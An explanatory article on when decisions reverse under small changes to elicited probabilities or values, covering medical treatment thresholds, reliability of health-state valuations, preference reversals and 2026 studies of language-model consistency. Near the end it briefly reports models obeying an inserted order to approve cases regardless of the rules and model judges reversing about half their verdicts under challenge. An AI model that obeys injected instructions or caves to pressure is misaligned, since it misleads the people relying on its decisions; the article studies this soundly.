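# Decisions that reverse under small changes to elicited values or probabilities

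## When does a small change in an input reverse a decision?

Decision analysis is a method for choosing an action when the facts are uncertain. The analyst lists the possible actions and states of the world, assigns each state a probability, estimates the loss from each action in each state, and recommends the action with the lowest average loss. Physicians use it to decide whom to treat, and health economists use it to compare treatments and prevention programmes. More recently, programmers have built it into software agents that run on language models.

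Some of the numbers used in a decision are measured, such as the rate of bleeding in a drug trial. Many others are *elicited inputs*, which are probabilities or values obtained by asking a person or a model. For example, a physician might put the chance of disease at about one in five, a patient might say how bad a month of side effects would be compared with the illness, and a language model might give a probability of 0.22 when prompted.

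Elicited inputs are rough. A physician who estimates a probability of 0.22 today might have said 0.18 last week about the same chart, and probably wouldn't defend one figure over the other. This usually does no harm, because every estimate the physician might plausibly have given leads to the same action. But sometimes the calculation favors treatment at 0.22 and no treatment at 0.18, so the patient's care depends on when the physician was asked.

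### The treat-or-wait example

Suppose a physician must either treat a patient who may have a disease now or wait, and no further test is available. Treating a healthy person has a loss of 1, for the side effects and wasted effort, and leaving a sick person untreated has a loss of 4. Treating a sick person or leaving a healthy one alone has a loss of 0. The units are arbitrary, and only the 4-to-1 ratio between the two losses matters.

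Call the probability of illness *p*. The *expected loss* of an action is its loss in each possible state, weighted by the probability of that state and summed. Treating goes wrong only if the patient is healthy, and waiting goes wrong only if the patient is sick, so:

expected loss of treating = (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

expected loss of waiting = p × 4 = 4p

If the physician gives a probability p of 0.22, treating has an expected loss of 0.78 and waiting 0.88, so the recommendation is to treat. If the physician gives 0.18, the expected losses are 0.82 and 0.72, and the recommendation is to wait. The two losses are equal when 1 − p = 4p, or p = 0.20. This is the *switch point*, the value of an input at which two actions have equal expected loss and the recommendation changes. The *margin* is the difference in expected loss between the best action and the next best.

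| Reported p | Loss if treating | Loss if waiting | Best action | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | wait | 0.50 |
| 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.72 | wait | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | either | 0 |
| 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.88 | treat | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.60 | treat | 1.00 |

### The general threshold

Now let an unnecessary treatment cost *a* and a missed illness cost *b*. Treating is better when (1 − p)a < pb. Adding pa to both sides gives a < p(a + b), so the physician should treat when

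p > a / (a + b).

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed illness is relative to an unnecessary treatment. If a missed illness is *r* times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + r), so r = 4 gives the 0.20 in the example. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to decisions by language models. Their cases range from a missed event being ten times as bad as a false alarm to a false alarm being ten times as bad as a missed event, which gives thresholds from 0.091 to 0.909.

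The rule comes from medicine, where Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published it in "Therapeutic Decision Making" (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1975). They used utilities, which measure how good an outcome is, whereas the example above uses losses. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation. The patient is either sick or healthy and is either treated or not, which gives four outcomes. The net benefit B is the utility of treating a sick patient minus the utility of not treating them. The net harm H is the utility of not treating a healthy patient minus the utility of treating them. Treating is better when pB > (1 − p)H, where p is the probability that the patient is sick, so the threshold is 1/(1 + B/H). In the treat-or-wait example, B is 4 and H is 1.

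The example can use zeros because only the difference between the two actions within each state affects the choice. The analyst can therefore set the value of the better action in each state to zero without changing the decision. Treating sick people does have side effects, but B is already net of them.

In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (1999), Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list among the model's assumptions that the patient has a single illness or none and that a well-defined, effective treatment exists. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the probability and the utilities must be independent. This condition fails, for instance, when a treatment aims to prevent a second blood clot and physicians define the disease by the occurrence of that clot, because the analyst then counts the same event twice, as both a probability and a harm.

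The costs are usually elicited inputs too. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the treatment threshold for this form of meningitis depends on the subjective weight that clinicians and informed patients give to risks and benefits, and that there is no consensus on how best to determine it. The threshold can therefore be as uncertain as the probability the physician compares with it. Pauker and Kassirer seem to have recognized this from the start. According to Gouvernet and colleagues, their 1975 article held that physicians could use the model without exact values for the benefits, costs and probability, and proposed a sensitivity analysis (recomputing the answer with different inputs) to judge how sound the conclusion was.

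More actions bring more switch points. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds a third option to the threshold model, ordering a test that carries some risk of its own, and derives two thresholds. The rule is to withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

### The loss changes smoothly and the action jumps

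If the physician always takes the better action, the expected loss is the smaller of 4p (waiting) and 1 − p (treating). As p increases from 0, this loss rises by 0.04 per percentage point until it peaks at 0.80 at the switch point, p = 0.20. It then falls by 0.01 per point. The loss doesn't jump at the switch point. It is 0.796 at p = 0.199 and 0.799 at p = 0.201, even though the best action changes abruptly from waiting to treating between those two probabilities.

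A choice from a finite list of strategies can reverse under a small change in an input. Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012), in *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, show that each strategy's expected utility is a straight line in any one probability parameter when the others stay fixed. The best achievable value follows the highest line (or the lowest, for losses), so it forms connected straight segments. Where two segments meet, the best strategy changes but the value does not jump. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which lies on a continuum, and the decision, which is to act or not.

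Allowing partial treatment would not necessarily prevent the reversal. If a physician could give any dose from none to full, and both kinds of loss changed in proportion to the dose, the best choice would still be no treatment below 0.20 and full treatment above it.

The loss changes smoothly only on average. Near the switch point, the two actions have almost the same expected loss, but their losses for a particular patient can differ widely. If two sick patients have the same chart, but one is scored at 0.19 and the other at 0.21, the first suffers a loss of 4 and the second a loss of 0.

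### How close is too close

The *reversal distance* of a recommendation is the size of the smallest change in the inputs that makes another action best, in a stated measure of distance. If only p can change and distance is measured in percentage points, the recommendation to treat at 0.22 has a reversal distance of two points. A recommendation is *fragile* if its reversal distance is smaller than the plausible error in its inputs. If the physician's estimate of p could easily be off by five points, the recommendation at 0.22 is fragile and the one at 0.40 is not.

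The margin can be a misleading measure of fragility. In the two-action case, it equals the distance from the switch point multiplied by a + b. Restating the costs as 100 and 400 therefore raises the margin at p = 0.22 from 0.10 to 10, but the reversal distance is still two percentage points. A decision with a tiny margin can also be impossible to reverse by changing p. If a second drug does exactly what the first one does but costs 0.01 more whether or not the patient is sick, the first drug is better by only 0.01, but it is better at every value of p.

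Small changes in the losses can also reverse the decision. At p = 0.22, it changes from "treat" to "wait" if the loss assigned to a missed illness falls from 4 to below about 3.55, or if the loss assigned to an unnecessary treatment rises from 1 to above about 1.13. Changes of 11 to 13 percent are small for numbers that someone arrived at by judging how bad one misfortune is compared with another.

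Small errors in two inputs can also reverse a decision together when neither would do so alone. Suppose the physician is sure of p to within one percentage point, so that it lies between 0.21 and 0.23, and the loss from a missed illness lies between 3.75 and 4.25. If p is 0.21 and the loss is 4, treating is still better, with an expected loss of 0.79 against 0.84 for waiting. If p is 0.22 and the loss is 3.75, treating is also better, with 0.78 against 0.825. But if both are at the lower ends of their ranges, waiting is slightly better, with an expected loss of 0.7875 against 0.79 for treating.

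Krahn, Naglie and colleagues (1997), in *Primer on Medical Decision Analysis*, call a result "sensitive" to an input if the decision switches at some value within that input's plausible range. They add that a result that holds when inputs are changed one at a time may still reverse when several change together. In their example of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, taking a biopsy and treating only the patients who test positive scores 0.9435 on a utility scale, against 0.9215 for treating everyone. Treating everyone scores higher only if the burden of a biopsy and the utility of living with the disease are both near the extremes of their plausible ranges. They call that unlikely but say they cannot tell how unlikely, since analysts seldom know how probable the different values within a plausible range are.

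### Better evidence and noisy reports

A reversal can be the right response to new evidence. Suppose the physician who said 0.22 learns that the patient's fever has gone and revises the figure to 0.18. The recommendation changes from treating to waiting, as it should. If the physician instead looks at the same chart twice and says 0.22 the first time and 0.18 the second, the recommendation changes in the same way without any new evidence to justify it.

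A reported probability p can change because of new evidence or because of a careless report, and the size of the change does not show which. Weak but genuine evidence may move p by two points, and a careless report may move it by twenty. If p is now 0.18, the calculation gives the same result whatever caused the change. To find out which kind of reversal has occurred, somebody has to hold the evidence fixed and ask for p again.

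A change in values is also a proper reason to reverse a decision. If a patient decides that side effects matter twice as much as before, the harm of an unnecessary treatment rises from 1 to 2 and the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.33, so at p = 0.22 waiting is now right. The change should affect the threshold but not p, because caring more about side effects does not make the patient less likely to be ill.

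Yamin and colleagues built their experiment on coherent decision-making around that distinction. They gave six small language models written cases from 20 domains, including medicine and finance, and asked for the probability of an event from the evidence alone, averaging five answers. Then, in a fresh context with the same evidence, they added costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. The costs should have changed only the decision, but when the models answered without reasoning first, their stated probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond sampling noise. That is many times the 0.02 gap between 0.22 and the switch point. The result shows that a stated probability can shift a long way when nothing relevant to it has changed, but the models had at most 12 billion parameters, far below the frontier, so the size of the shift is no guide to how the best systems behave.

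### Software that asks for its own inputs

A physician who estimates a probability of 0.22 when the threshold for acting is near 0.20 will often notice that the case is close, and may look at the chart again. Software checks for close cases only if someone has programmed it to, and more and more software now produces its own elicited inputs and acts on the result.

*From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system for a household agent that has to find objects in rooms it cannot see into. A language model estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each scenario is and how much an action would help if the scenario held. The program multiplies the two estimates, subtracts a penalty for walking or sending a message, and selects the action with the highest score. No person supplies or reviews the estimates. *Value of Information* (2026) similarly uses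 a language model to produce a probability distribution over what a user might want. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that the probabilities elicited from capable models are highly informative, although the models' actions do not always follow from them.

An occasional arbitrary reversal matters more in medical triage than in household chores. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) studied advice on whether to go to an emergency department, treating it as a treat-or-wait decision. They asked language models for the probability of an emergency and, separately, for a recommendation, then inferred how many times worse than a needless visit a missed emergency would have to be to explain each model's answers. When the models had no instruction about priorities, this ratio varied widely between them and also shifted with the amount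 of reasoning a model did. With a ratio of 5, the recommendation switches to going to hospital when the probability of an emergency reaches 16.7 percent, and with a ratio of 10 it switches at 9.1 percent. A patient with a 12 percent chance of an emergency is therefore advised to stay at home under the first ratio and to go to hospital under the second, although whoever deploys the model may never have chosen between them.

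Software has begun to make similar treatment decisions without a physician. In Utah, an AI service called Doctronic renews prescriptions under a state programme that waives certain rules for new technology. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were reviewing every order in the initial phase and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. According to *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), the pilot is designed so that physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. The volume is still small, with the AI completing fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September 2026.

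At larger volumes it matters a great deal whether the errors are independent. Suppose 10,000 patients each have a 0.22 chance of illness, and the reported probabilities scatter around that figure in a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points. About a third of the reports will fall below the treatment threshold of 0.20, so about a third of the patients will go untreated while others exactly like them get the drug. The split is arbitrary, but most patients still get the drug. Now suppose a single model answers the same prompt for all of them, and a quirk of the wording makes it report 0.18 every time, so that everyone goes untreated. On average 2,200 of them are sick, for a total loss of 8,800, compared with 7,800 if everyone were treated. Ten thousand physicians would be unlikely to make the same four-point mistake in the same direction, but a widely used model can do it because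 of one badly worded question.

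## How much do reported probabilities and values vary when people are asked?

To find out how far off elicited values and probabilities might be, researchers ask people the same question later, or a different question about the same thing, and compare the answers. Health economists have done this with the value of a health state, and psychologists with the value of a bet.

### Three ways to value a state of health

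Health economists usually rate states of health on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health. In the *standard gamble*, a respondent compares living in a given state for certain with a treatment that either restores perfect health or kills immediately. The interviewer varies the risk of death until the respondent finds the two options equally good. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 10 percent gives the state a value of 0.90.

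The *time trade-off* replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. *Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration* gives the example of a person who expects to live 20 more years and would give up 10 of them for perfect health, which puts the value of their condition at 0.5. With a *rating scale*, the respondent sacrifices nothing and marks the state on a line, often drawn as a thermometer, between the worst and the best imaginable health.

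Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel (1997), in *The Comparability and Reliability of Five Health-State Valuation Methods*, put the same 104 students through all three methods in two sessions ten days apart. The students also said how much of their monthly budget they would give up to be healthy again, a method called willingness to pay. They valued 13 states, and every scale ran from the worst to the best imaginable health, so that the numbers were comparable. These are the average values for four of the states:

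| State of health | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Rating scale | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some pain, no other problem | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Some pain and some anxiety | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Severe pain, some anxiety, some trouble with walking and usual activities | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Severe pain, some anxiety, severe trouble with walking, self-care and usual activities | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

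The standard gamble and the time trade-off gave averages within about 0.07 of each other for all 13 states. The rating scale gave lower values than both for every state, mostly by 0.2 to 0.4. *Evaluation of Preference and Utility Measures for Transoral Thyroidectomy* found a difference in the same direction for thyroid surgery. It suggests that people dislike the risk in the standard gamble and overestimate small probabilities, so they accept less risk, which raises the state's value.

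A consistent difference between methods would be harmless if a formula could remove it. Krabbe and colleagues found a simple curve that predicted the average rating from the average standard gamble value, explaining 96 percent of the variation across the 13 states. The curve would be much less useful for a single patient. Individual students' values for the same state had a correlation of 0.69 between standard gamble and time trade-off, but only 0.15 to 0.25 between every other pair of methods, so a student's rating of a state was a poor guide to the risk that student would take to escape it.

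Reported values also vary with the details of the method. Dolan (1997), in *Issues in the Valuation of Health Outcomes*, analysed interviews with the British public that used two versions each of the standard gamble and the time trade-off. In one version, the interviewer used a board and alternated between high and low offers. In the other, respondents saw all the offers listed on a page. Values differed more between the two versions of a method than between the two methods, and Dolan concluded that no single set of conversion formulas was likely to work. When Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, changed only the length of life in the question, from ten years to the respondent's own remaining life expectancy, the values tended to fall.

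### Asking the same question twice

In retest studies, people answer the same question again after days or weeks. These studies often report an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone repeats their answers exactly and near 0 if a person's first answer doesn't help predict the second.

In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, 21 people in Lebanon repeated a standard gamble interview after three to four weeks. The average value changed by only 0.009, but individual answers changed much more, in directions that cancelled out. The intraclass correlation was 0.667. The study's test statistic implies that the difference between a person's two answers about the same health state had a standard deviation of about 0.22. If both answers were equally noisy, a single answer had a typical error of about 0.15. Six of the 21 people also reversed the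 order of the two worst states.

Other groups show similar or greater scatter. *Reliability of the quality of life-aged care consumers (QOL-ACC) and EQ-5D-5L* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.70 for 78 older people who rated their own health twice, although some of the difference between ratings may reflect real changes in health. In *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons*, agreement between interviews 3 to 16 days apart was substantial for the rating scale but only moderate for the time trade-off. The rating scale may therefore be the more consistent method, but it disagrees most with the others, and its consistency does not necessarily make its results correct.

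Adolescents were less consistent. In *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, Kendall's tau between the two occasions ranged from 0.20 to 0.40 across the three methods. Tau measures how far respondents keep the same order relative to each other. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.30 means that 65 percent of pairs of respondents keep their order, against 50 percent expected by chance.

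### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Random scatter of this kind should push answers up about as often as down. *Preference reversal* experiments show errors that mostly go one way. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets like this one:

- The likely bet has a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. On average it pays 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95.
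- The long shot has a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. On average it pays 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94.

In the experiment, 173 students first saw the bets in pairs and picked the one in each pair that they would rather play. About an hour later they saw each bet alone, imagined that they owned a ticket to play it, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. A student who prefers the likely bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 73 percent of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely bet. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but pricing the likely bet higher, was rare, and 83 percent of the students never showed it.

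Indifference does not seem to explain the reversals, because students who reversed had rated their preference for the bet they chose as strongly as those who did not. Carelessness does not fully explain them either. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money, answered every question three times and heard their earlier answers before the last round. They still reversed more than half the time when they had chosen the likely bet.

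Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that a person naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downward for the odds, but not far enough. The long shot has the bigger prize and needs the bigger adjustment, so it ends up overpriced. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In a further experiment with 49 pairs of bets, making the long shot's prize relatively larger raised its price but had no effect on choices, while the size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

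*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes experiments that David Grether and Charles Plott, like other economists sceptical of preference reversals, ran in 1979 and "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They used a selling procedure that rewards honesty. The seller names a price for a bet, and then an offer is drawn at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the seller receives the offer, and otherwise plays the bet. Overstating the price gains the seller nothing and may lose an offer they would have preferred to the bet. Reversals were more common when participants played for real money than when they received fixed pay.

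Later studies have also found the effect. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel, in *Attention and salience in preference reversals*, found it in two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and tests fixed in advance. Neumann-Böhme, Lipman and colleagues (2021), in *Trust me; I know what I am doing*, found it among 248 medical and economics students who advised imaginary patients on treatments and imaginary clients on investments. The health questions used years of life instead of money. For choices of the likely bet, the table gives the share that the same person's valuations contradicted.

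| Experiment | Reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices, real bets | 56% |
| Grether and Plott, fixed pay | 56% |
| Grether and Plott, real bets | 70% |
| Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel, online | 67–70% |
| Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel, laboratory | 60–63% |
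| Neumann-Böhme and colleagues, health, open question | 66% |
| Neumann-Böhme and colleagues, health, list of offers | 57% |

These bets were designed to produce reversals, so the rates don't carry over to decisions in general. But similar shifts occur in judgments that look more like real medical policy. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) described pairs of cancer programmes. One programme in each pair saved more patients, and the other spared them a painful symptom. Participants who chose between the programmes or rated them favoured the one that saved more lives in 60 percent of cases. Other participants filled in a missing survival rate to make the two programmes equally ethical, and their answers favoured saving more lives in 85 percent of cases.

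### Probabilities from experts

Probabilities, unlike values, can eventually be checked against what happens. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, it rains on 70 percent of the days they gave a 70 percent chance of rain. The best-known failure is overconfidence, in which experts give ranges that are too narrow, so the true value falls outside them more often than the experts expect.

Overconfidence makes recommendations look more stable than they are. Suppose a physician puts the chance of illness at 0.30 and is 90 percent sure that it lies between 0.25 and 0.35. The switch point of 0.20 is outside that range. But if such ranges contain the truth only half the time, and the errors follow a bell curve, a range that contained the truth 90 percent of the time would be about 2.4 times as wide. It would run from 0.18 to 0.42, which includes the switch point.

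Researchers have designed formal protocols to limit such errors, and the protocols differ in how they turn several opinions into one. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) describes three of them:

- The Sheffield method brings experts together for a discussion with a facilitator. They may build a probability distribution by placing chips in bins.
- Cooke's method pools the experts' separate distributions and gives more weight to those who were accurate and informative on test questions.
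- The Delphi method has experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing anonymous feedback from the others.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a version of the IDEA protocol in which each expert first makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons. The group then discusses the main disagreements, and each expert revises their estimate. To counter overconfidence, IDEA also uses a four-step question, in which experts typically give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the range contains the true value.

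Consulting more experts has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) notes that studies have found strong correlations between experts' judgments, and that sharing all the evidence beforehand, as formal protocols require, makes it hard to treat the judgments as independent. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of five percentage points and the errors are independent, the error in the average of ten experts' estimates has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that figure is 3.7 points, and adding more experts cannot bring it below 3.5.

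### Noise, or a value made by the question

One possible explanation for this variation is that people have a stable value but report it with random error. Each answer is then *v* + *e*, where *v* is the true value and *e* is an error that averages zero. Averaging *n* independent answers divides the typical error by the square root of *n*. If a patient's single answers are typically off by 0.15, reducing the error to 0.02 would take about 56 answers, which is tedious but possible in principle.

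On the other reading, people partly construct the value when asked for it, and the form of the question affects what they construct. An answer is then *v* + *b* + *e*, where *b* depends on the question and *e* is random error. Averaging repeated answers reduces *e* but not *b*. In the data from Krabbe and colleagues, about 100 students valued the state with some pain at an average of 0.70 on the rating scale and 0.92 by time trade-off. The random error in each average is only around 0.01, too small to explain the gap of 0.22.

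Averaging across methods doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which methods the analyst includes and how much weight each one gets. A patient who has never thought about trading years of life against pain may also have no settled value *v* before the interview, in which case the average depends on the interview as much as on the patient.

The evidence suggests that preference reversals come from both noise and systematic bias. Noise alone does not easily explain why the reversals go mostly in one direction, since, as Braga argues, randomness that produces one kind of inconsistency should also produce the other. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people took longer over the choices that they later contradicted, and explained the pattern by noisy valuations combined with overpricing of long shots. Neumann-Böhme and colleagues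 reduced reversals from 57.5 to 44.4 percent of all answers by replacing an open question with a list of offers. They point out that although this makes answers more consistent, it does not show that the answers are closer to people's true preferences, which the experiment could not identify.

### Errors beside a reversal distance of 0.02

In the treat-or-wait example, a reported probability of 0.22 is 0.02 above the switch point. The students' values show how far the switch point can move. Suppose the illness is the state in the third row of the table of health values, and the drug cures it completely but causes some pain for as long as the untreated illness would last. The switch point is then the loss from the side effects divided by the loss from the untreated illness, with both losses measured from the best imaginable health. The time trade-off values give 0.082/0.410 = 0.20, the same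 as in the example because the two states were picked to match it.

| Source of the values | Switch point | Best action at p = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | 0.20 | treat |
| Standard gamble | 0.19 | treat |
| Willingness to pay | 0.34 | wait |
| Rating scale | 0.43 | wait |
| Time trade-off, illness valued 0.15 too high | 0.32 | wait |
| Time trade-off, illness valued 0.15 too low | 0.15 | treat |

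The last two rows use the typical error of a single answer from the Lebanese retest. A much smaller error in the value of the side effects would also change the recommendation to waiting, because lowering that value from 0.918 to 0.909 raises the switch point above 0.22. Only the standard gamble and the time trade-off agree to within 0.02 here, and those results are averages over about 100 people.

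## How often do language models change a recommendation when nothing relevant has changed?

Language models are easier to retest than people. Retesting a person takes days or weeks, and the person may remember their first answer. A researcher can put the same question to a model thousands of times in separate conversations, and the model carries nothing over between them. In 2026, several groups did this to measure how often a model's advice changes while the facts stay the same.

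### Resampling, rewording and changed inputs

Suppose a model reads a patient's chart and recommends either treating or waiting. A researcher can test the stability of that recommendation in three ways:

- *Resampling* repeats exactly the same prompt. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the answer can vary.
- *Rewording* keeps the facts but expresses them differently, for example as a 78 percent chance of health instead of a 22 percent chance of illness.
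- *Changing the inputs* alters a fact, for example by lowering the chance of illness from 22 to 18 percent.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A short program that applies the 0.20 threshold from the treat-or-wait example gives the same answer every time, and for both wordings if it converts 78 percent healthy into 22 percent ill. It still reverses when p falls from 0.22 to 0.18, as it should with that threshold. A model that reports 0.18 every time because of a quirk in the prompt also looks stable under resampling, though another wording might make it report 0.22 every time. A model can also pass all three tests and be useless, for example by recommending treatment for everybody.

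Averaging repeated answers to one prompt does not remove the effect of the prompt's wording. In the *v* + *b* + *e* model of reported values, resampling varies the random error *e*, while rewording the prompt varies the bias *b*.

### The same probability as a gain or a loss

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested rewording on 240 decisions about health, money, education and careers, and legal disputes. In one, a person is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60 percent chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40 percent chance of no positive outcome. Every decision appeared with success probabilities of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain", with randomness set to zero.

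The answer differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4 percent of 6,644 comparisons. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 comparisons, or 0.63 percent.

| Model | Any change of answer | Direct yes-no reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% |
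| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% |

When the answer changed, the loss wording usually made the model more cautious. In 1,301 comparisons the model was uncertain about the gain version and answered "no" to the loss version, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92 percent of all the changes. The models also rated the action as riskier under the loss wording, and that shift was about five times as large when the chance of success was 20 percent as when it was 80 percent.

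How much this matters depends on how "uncertain" answers are handled. A person reading the advice can think about it for longer. But if software acts on "yes" and passes "uncertain" cases to a human, the wording determines whether the software or the human makes the decision. The scenarios also omit how good or bad the outcomes would be, so no answer is clearly correct, and "uncertain" is defensible for most of them. The experiment measures consistency, so a model that gave the same bad advice both times could still get a perfect score.

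To compare rewording with resampling, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran each version three times on three of the models. Repeats of the same version disagreed 7.1 percent of the time, while gain and loss versions disagreed 34.3 percent of the time, so a developer who checked only for repeatability would have missed most of the problem. The models' ranking also shifted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full set, but more often on the conversational prompts (32.0 against 14.1 percent).

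Telling the models to base their advice on the underlying probabilities cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2 to 22.8 percent. Stating both probabilities in one sentence cut it to 6.7 percent, about the same as when the same prompt was repeated. That sentence makes the gain and loss versions identical, so only random variation can make the answers differ. This is a useful step for software to take before it consults a model, but it doesn't make the model less sensitive to wording. The standard sentence may also introduce its own bias, since it mentions success first.

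### Moral dilemmas in four wordings

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) reworded 14 ethical dilemmas. In one, a repairman could rob a store to pay for an operation he cannot otherwise afford, which may prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The model agrees or disagrees with one of four proposals: he should rob the store, he should not rob the store, he should save his daughter even if it means robbing the store, or he should not save her if it means robbing the store. Agreeing with a positive proposal or disagreeing with a negative one counts as endorsing the robbery. They asked for 30 answers to each wording and measured the gap between the highest and lowest of the four endorsement rates.

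The researchers collected 39,975 usable answers from 26 models but excluded three models from the analysis because they too often failed to answer in the required format. The average gap was 0.52, on a scale where 0 means that wording made no difference and 1 means that it completely reversed the answer. Eight small open models averaged 0.81, while the larger American models and the larger Chinese models each averaged 0.36 as a group. Individual models ranged from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 1.00 for OLMo 3 7B, with GPT-5.1 at 0.20, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.44 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.71.

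These gaps probably overstate the inconsistency, because the four wordings are not strictly equivalent. Someone can think that an action is permissible without being required. That person will reject both "they should" and "they should not", and the scoring then records a complete reversal. The two proposals that mention the daughter are further off still, since a model may reject "they should not save their daughter" without approving of robbery. The endorsement rates, averaged over all the dilemmas, show how much depends on the wording in question:

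| Proposal | Small open models | Larger US models | Larger Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| They should not do it | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| They should reach the goal even if it means doing it | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| They should not reach the goal if it means doing it | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Between the two direct wordings, the average differs by 15 points for the larger American models and 4 points for the larger Chinese models, although shifts in opposite directions on different dilemmas may cancel out in these averages. The small models look badly inconsistent, because they disagreed with 71 percent of the "should" proposals and 80 percent of the "should not" proposals. Elkins and Chun suggest that such models overlook the word "not", but a model that disagrees with most proposals would produce similar numbers.

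Random sampling does not explain the gaps. In a follow-up test with the randomness set to zero, the average gap was 0.80, compared with 0.67 at the usual setting, a difference that chance could easily explain. Letting a model reason first narrowed the gap in some cases. For Grok 4.1 Fast, it fell from 0.48 to 0.23, but other model families improved less.

### Emotional stories and fixed rules

The same two researchers found almost no effect in a different kind of task. In Chun and Elkins (2026), *The Paradox of Robustness*, eight models decided grade appeals, loan applications and emergency triage cases by applying written rules. In one case, an applicant for a mortgage refinance has a credit score of 672, and the rules require at least 680, so the correct decision is to refuse. One version of the prompt adds a vivid story of hardship. Another adds an equally long passage about something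 irrelevant, such as a botanical garden. A third raises the credit score to 700, which makes approval the correct decision.

The hardship stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The decision differed in 2.9 percent of matched prompt pairs, split almost evenly between changes for and against the applicant. More intense stories had no larger effect than mild ones.

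A model that ignored every change would also pass this test, so it is important to check the version with changed facts. The models changed their decision correctly in 82 percent of those cases. Nearly all the failures came from two grade appeals that depended on whether the student's documentation was good enough, where the models responded correctly only 44 and 55 percent of the time. Their consistency in those two cases may therefore be partly a failure to respond to the facts.

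Some of the prompts told the models that personal stories were inadmissible, which makes the result less surprising, but Chun and Elkins report the same result without those instructions. Other irrelevant text did have an effect, as seven of the eight models complied when the researchers inserted a direct order to approve the case regardless.

In the loan example, the applicant misses the threshold by only 8 points, but the prompt gives both the score and the threshold, so the model only has to compare two numbers. The advice and ethics experiments gave no threshold, so the models had to weigh the outcomes themselves, which left room for wording to influence them. This may explain why the results differ so much, though no experiment here varies only whether a rule is present.

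### Model judges under challenge

Developers also use language models to judge which of two answers to a question is better. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each compare 100 pairs of answers. Of the 200 verdicts, 2 changed when the researchers repeated the question, and none changed when they neutrally asked the models to reconsider. But 49 percent of the verdicts reversed when the researchers challenged the models in favour of the losing answer.

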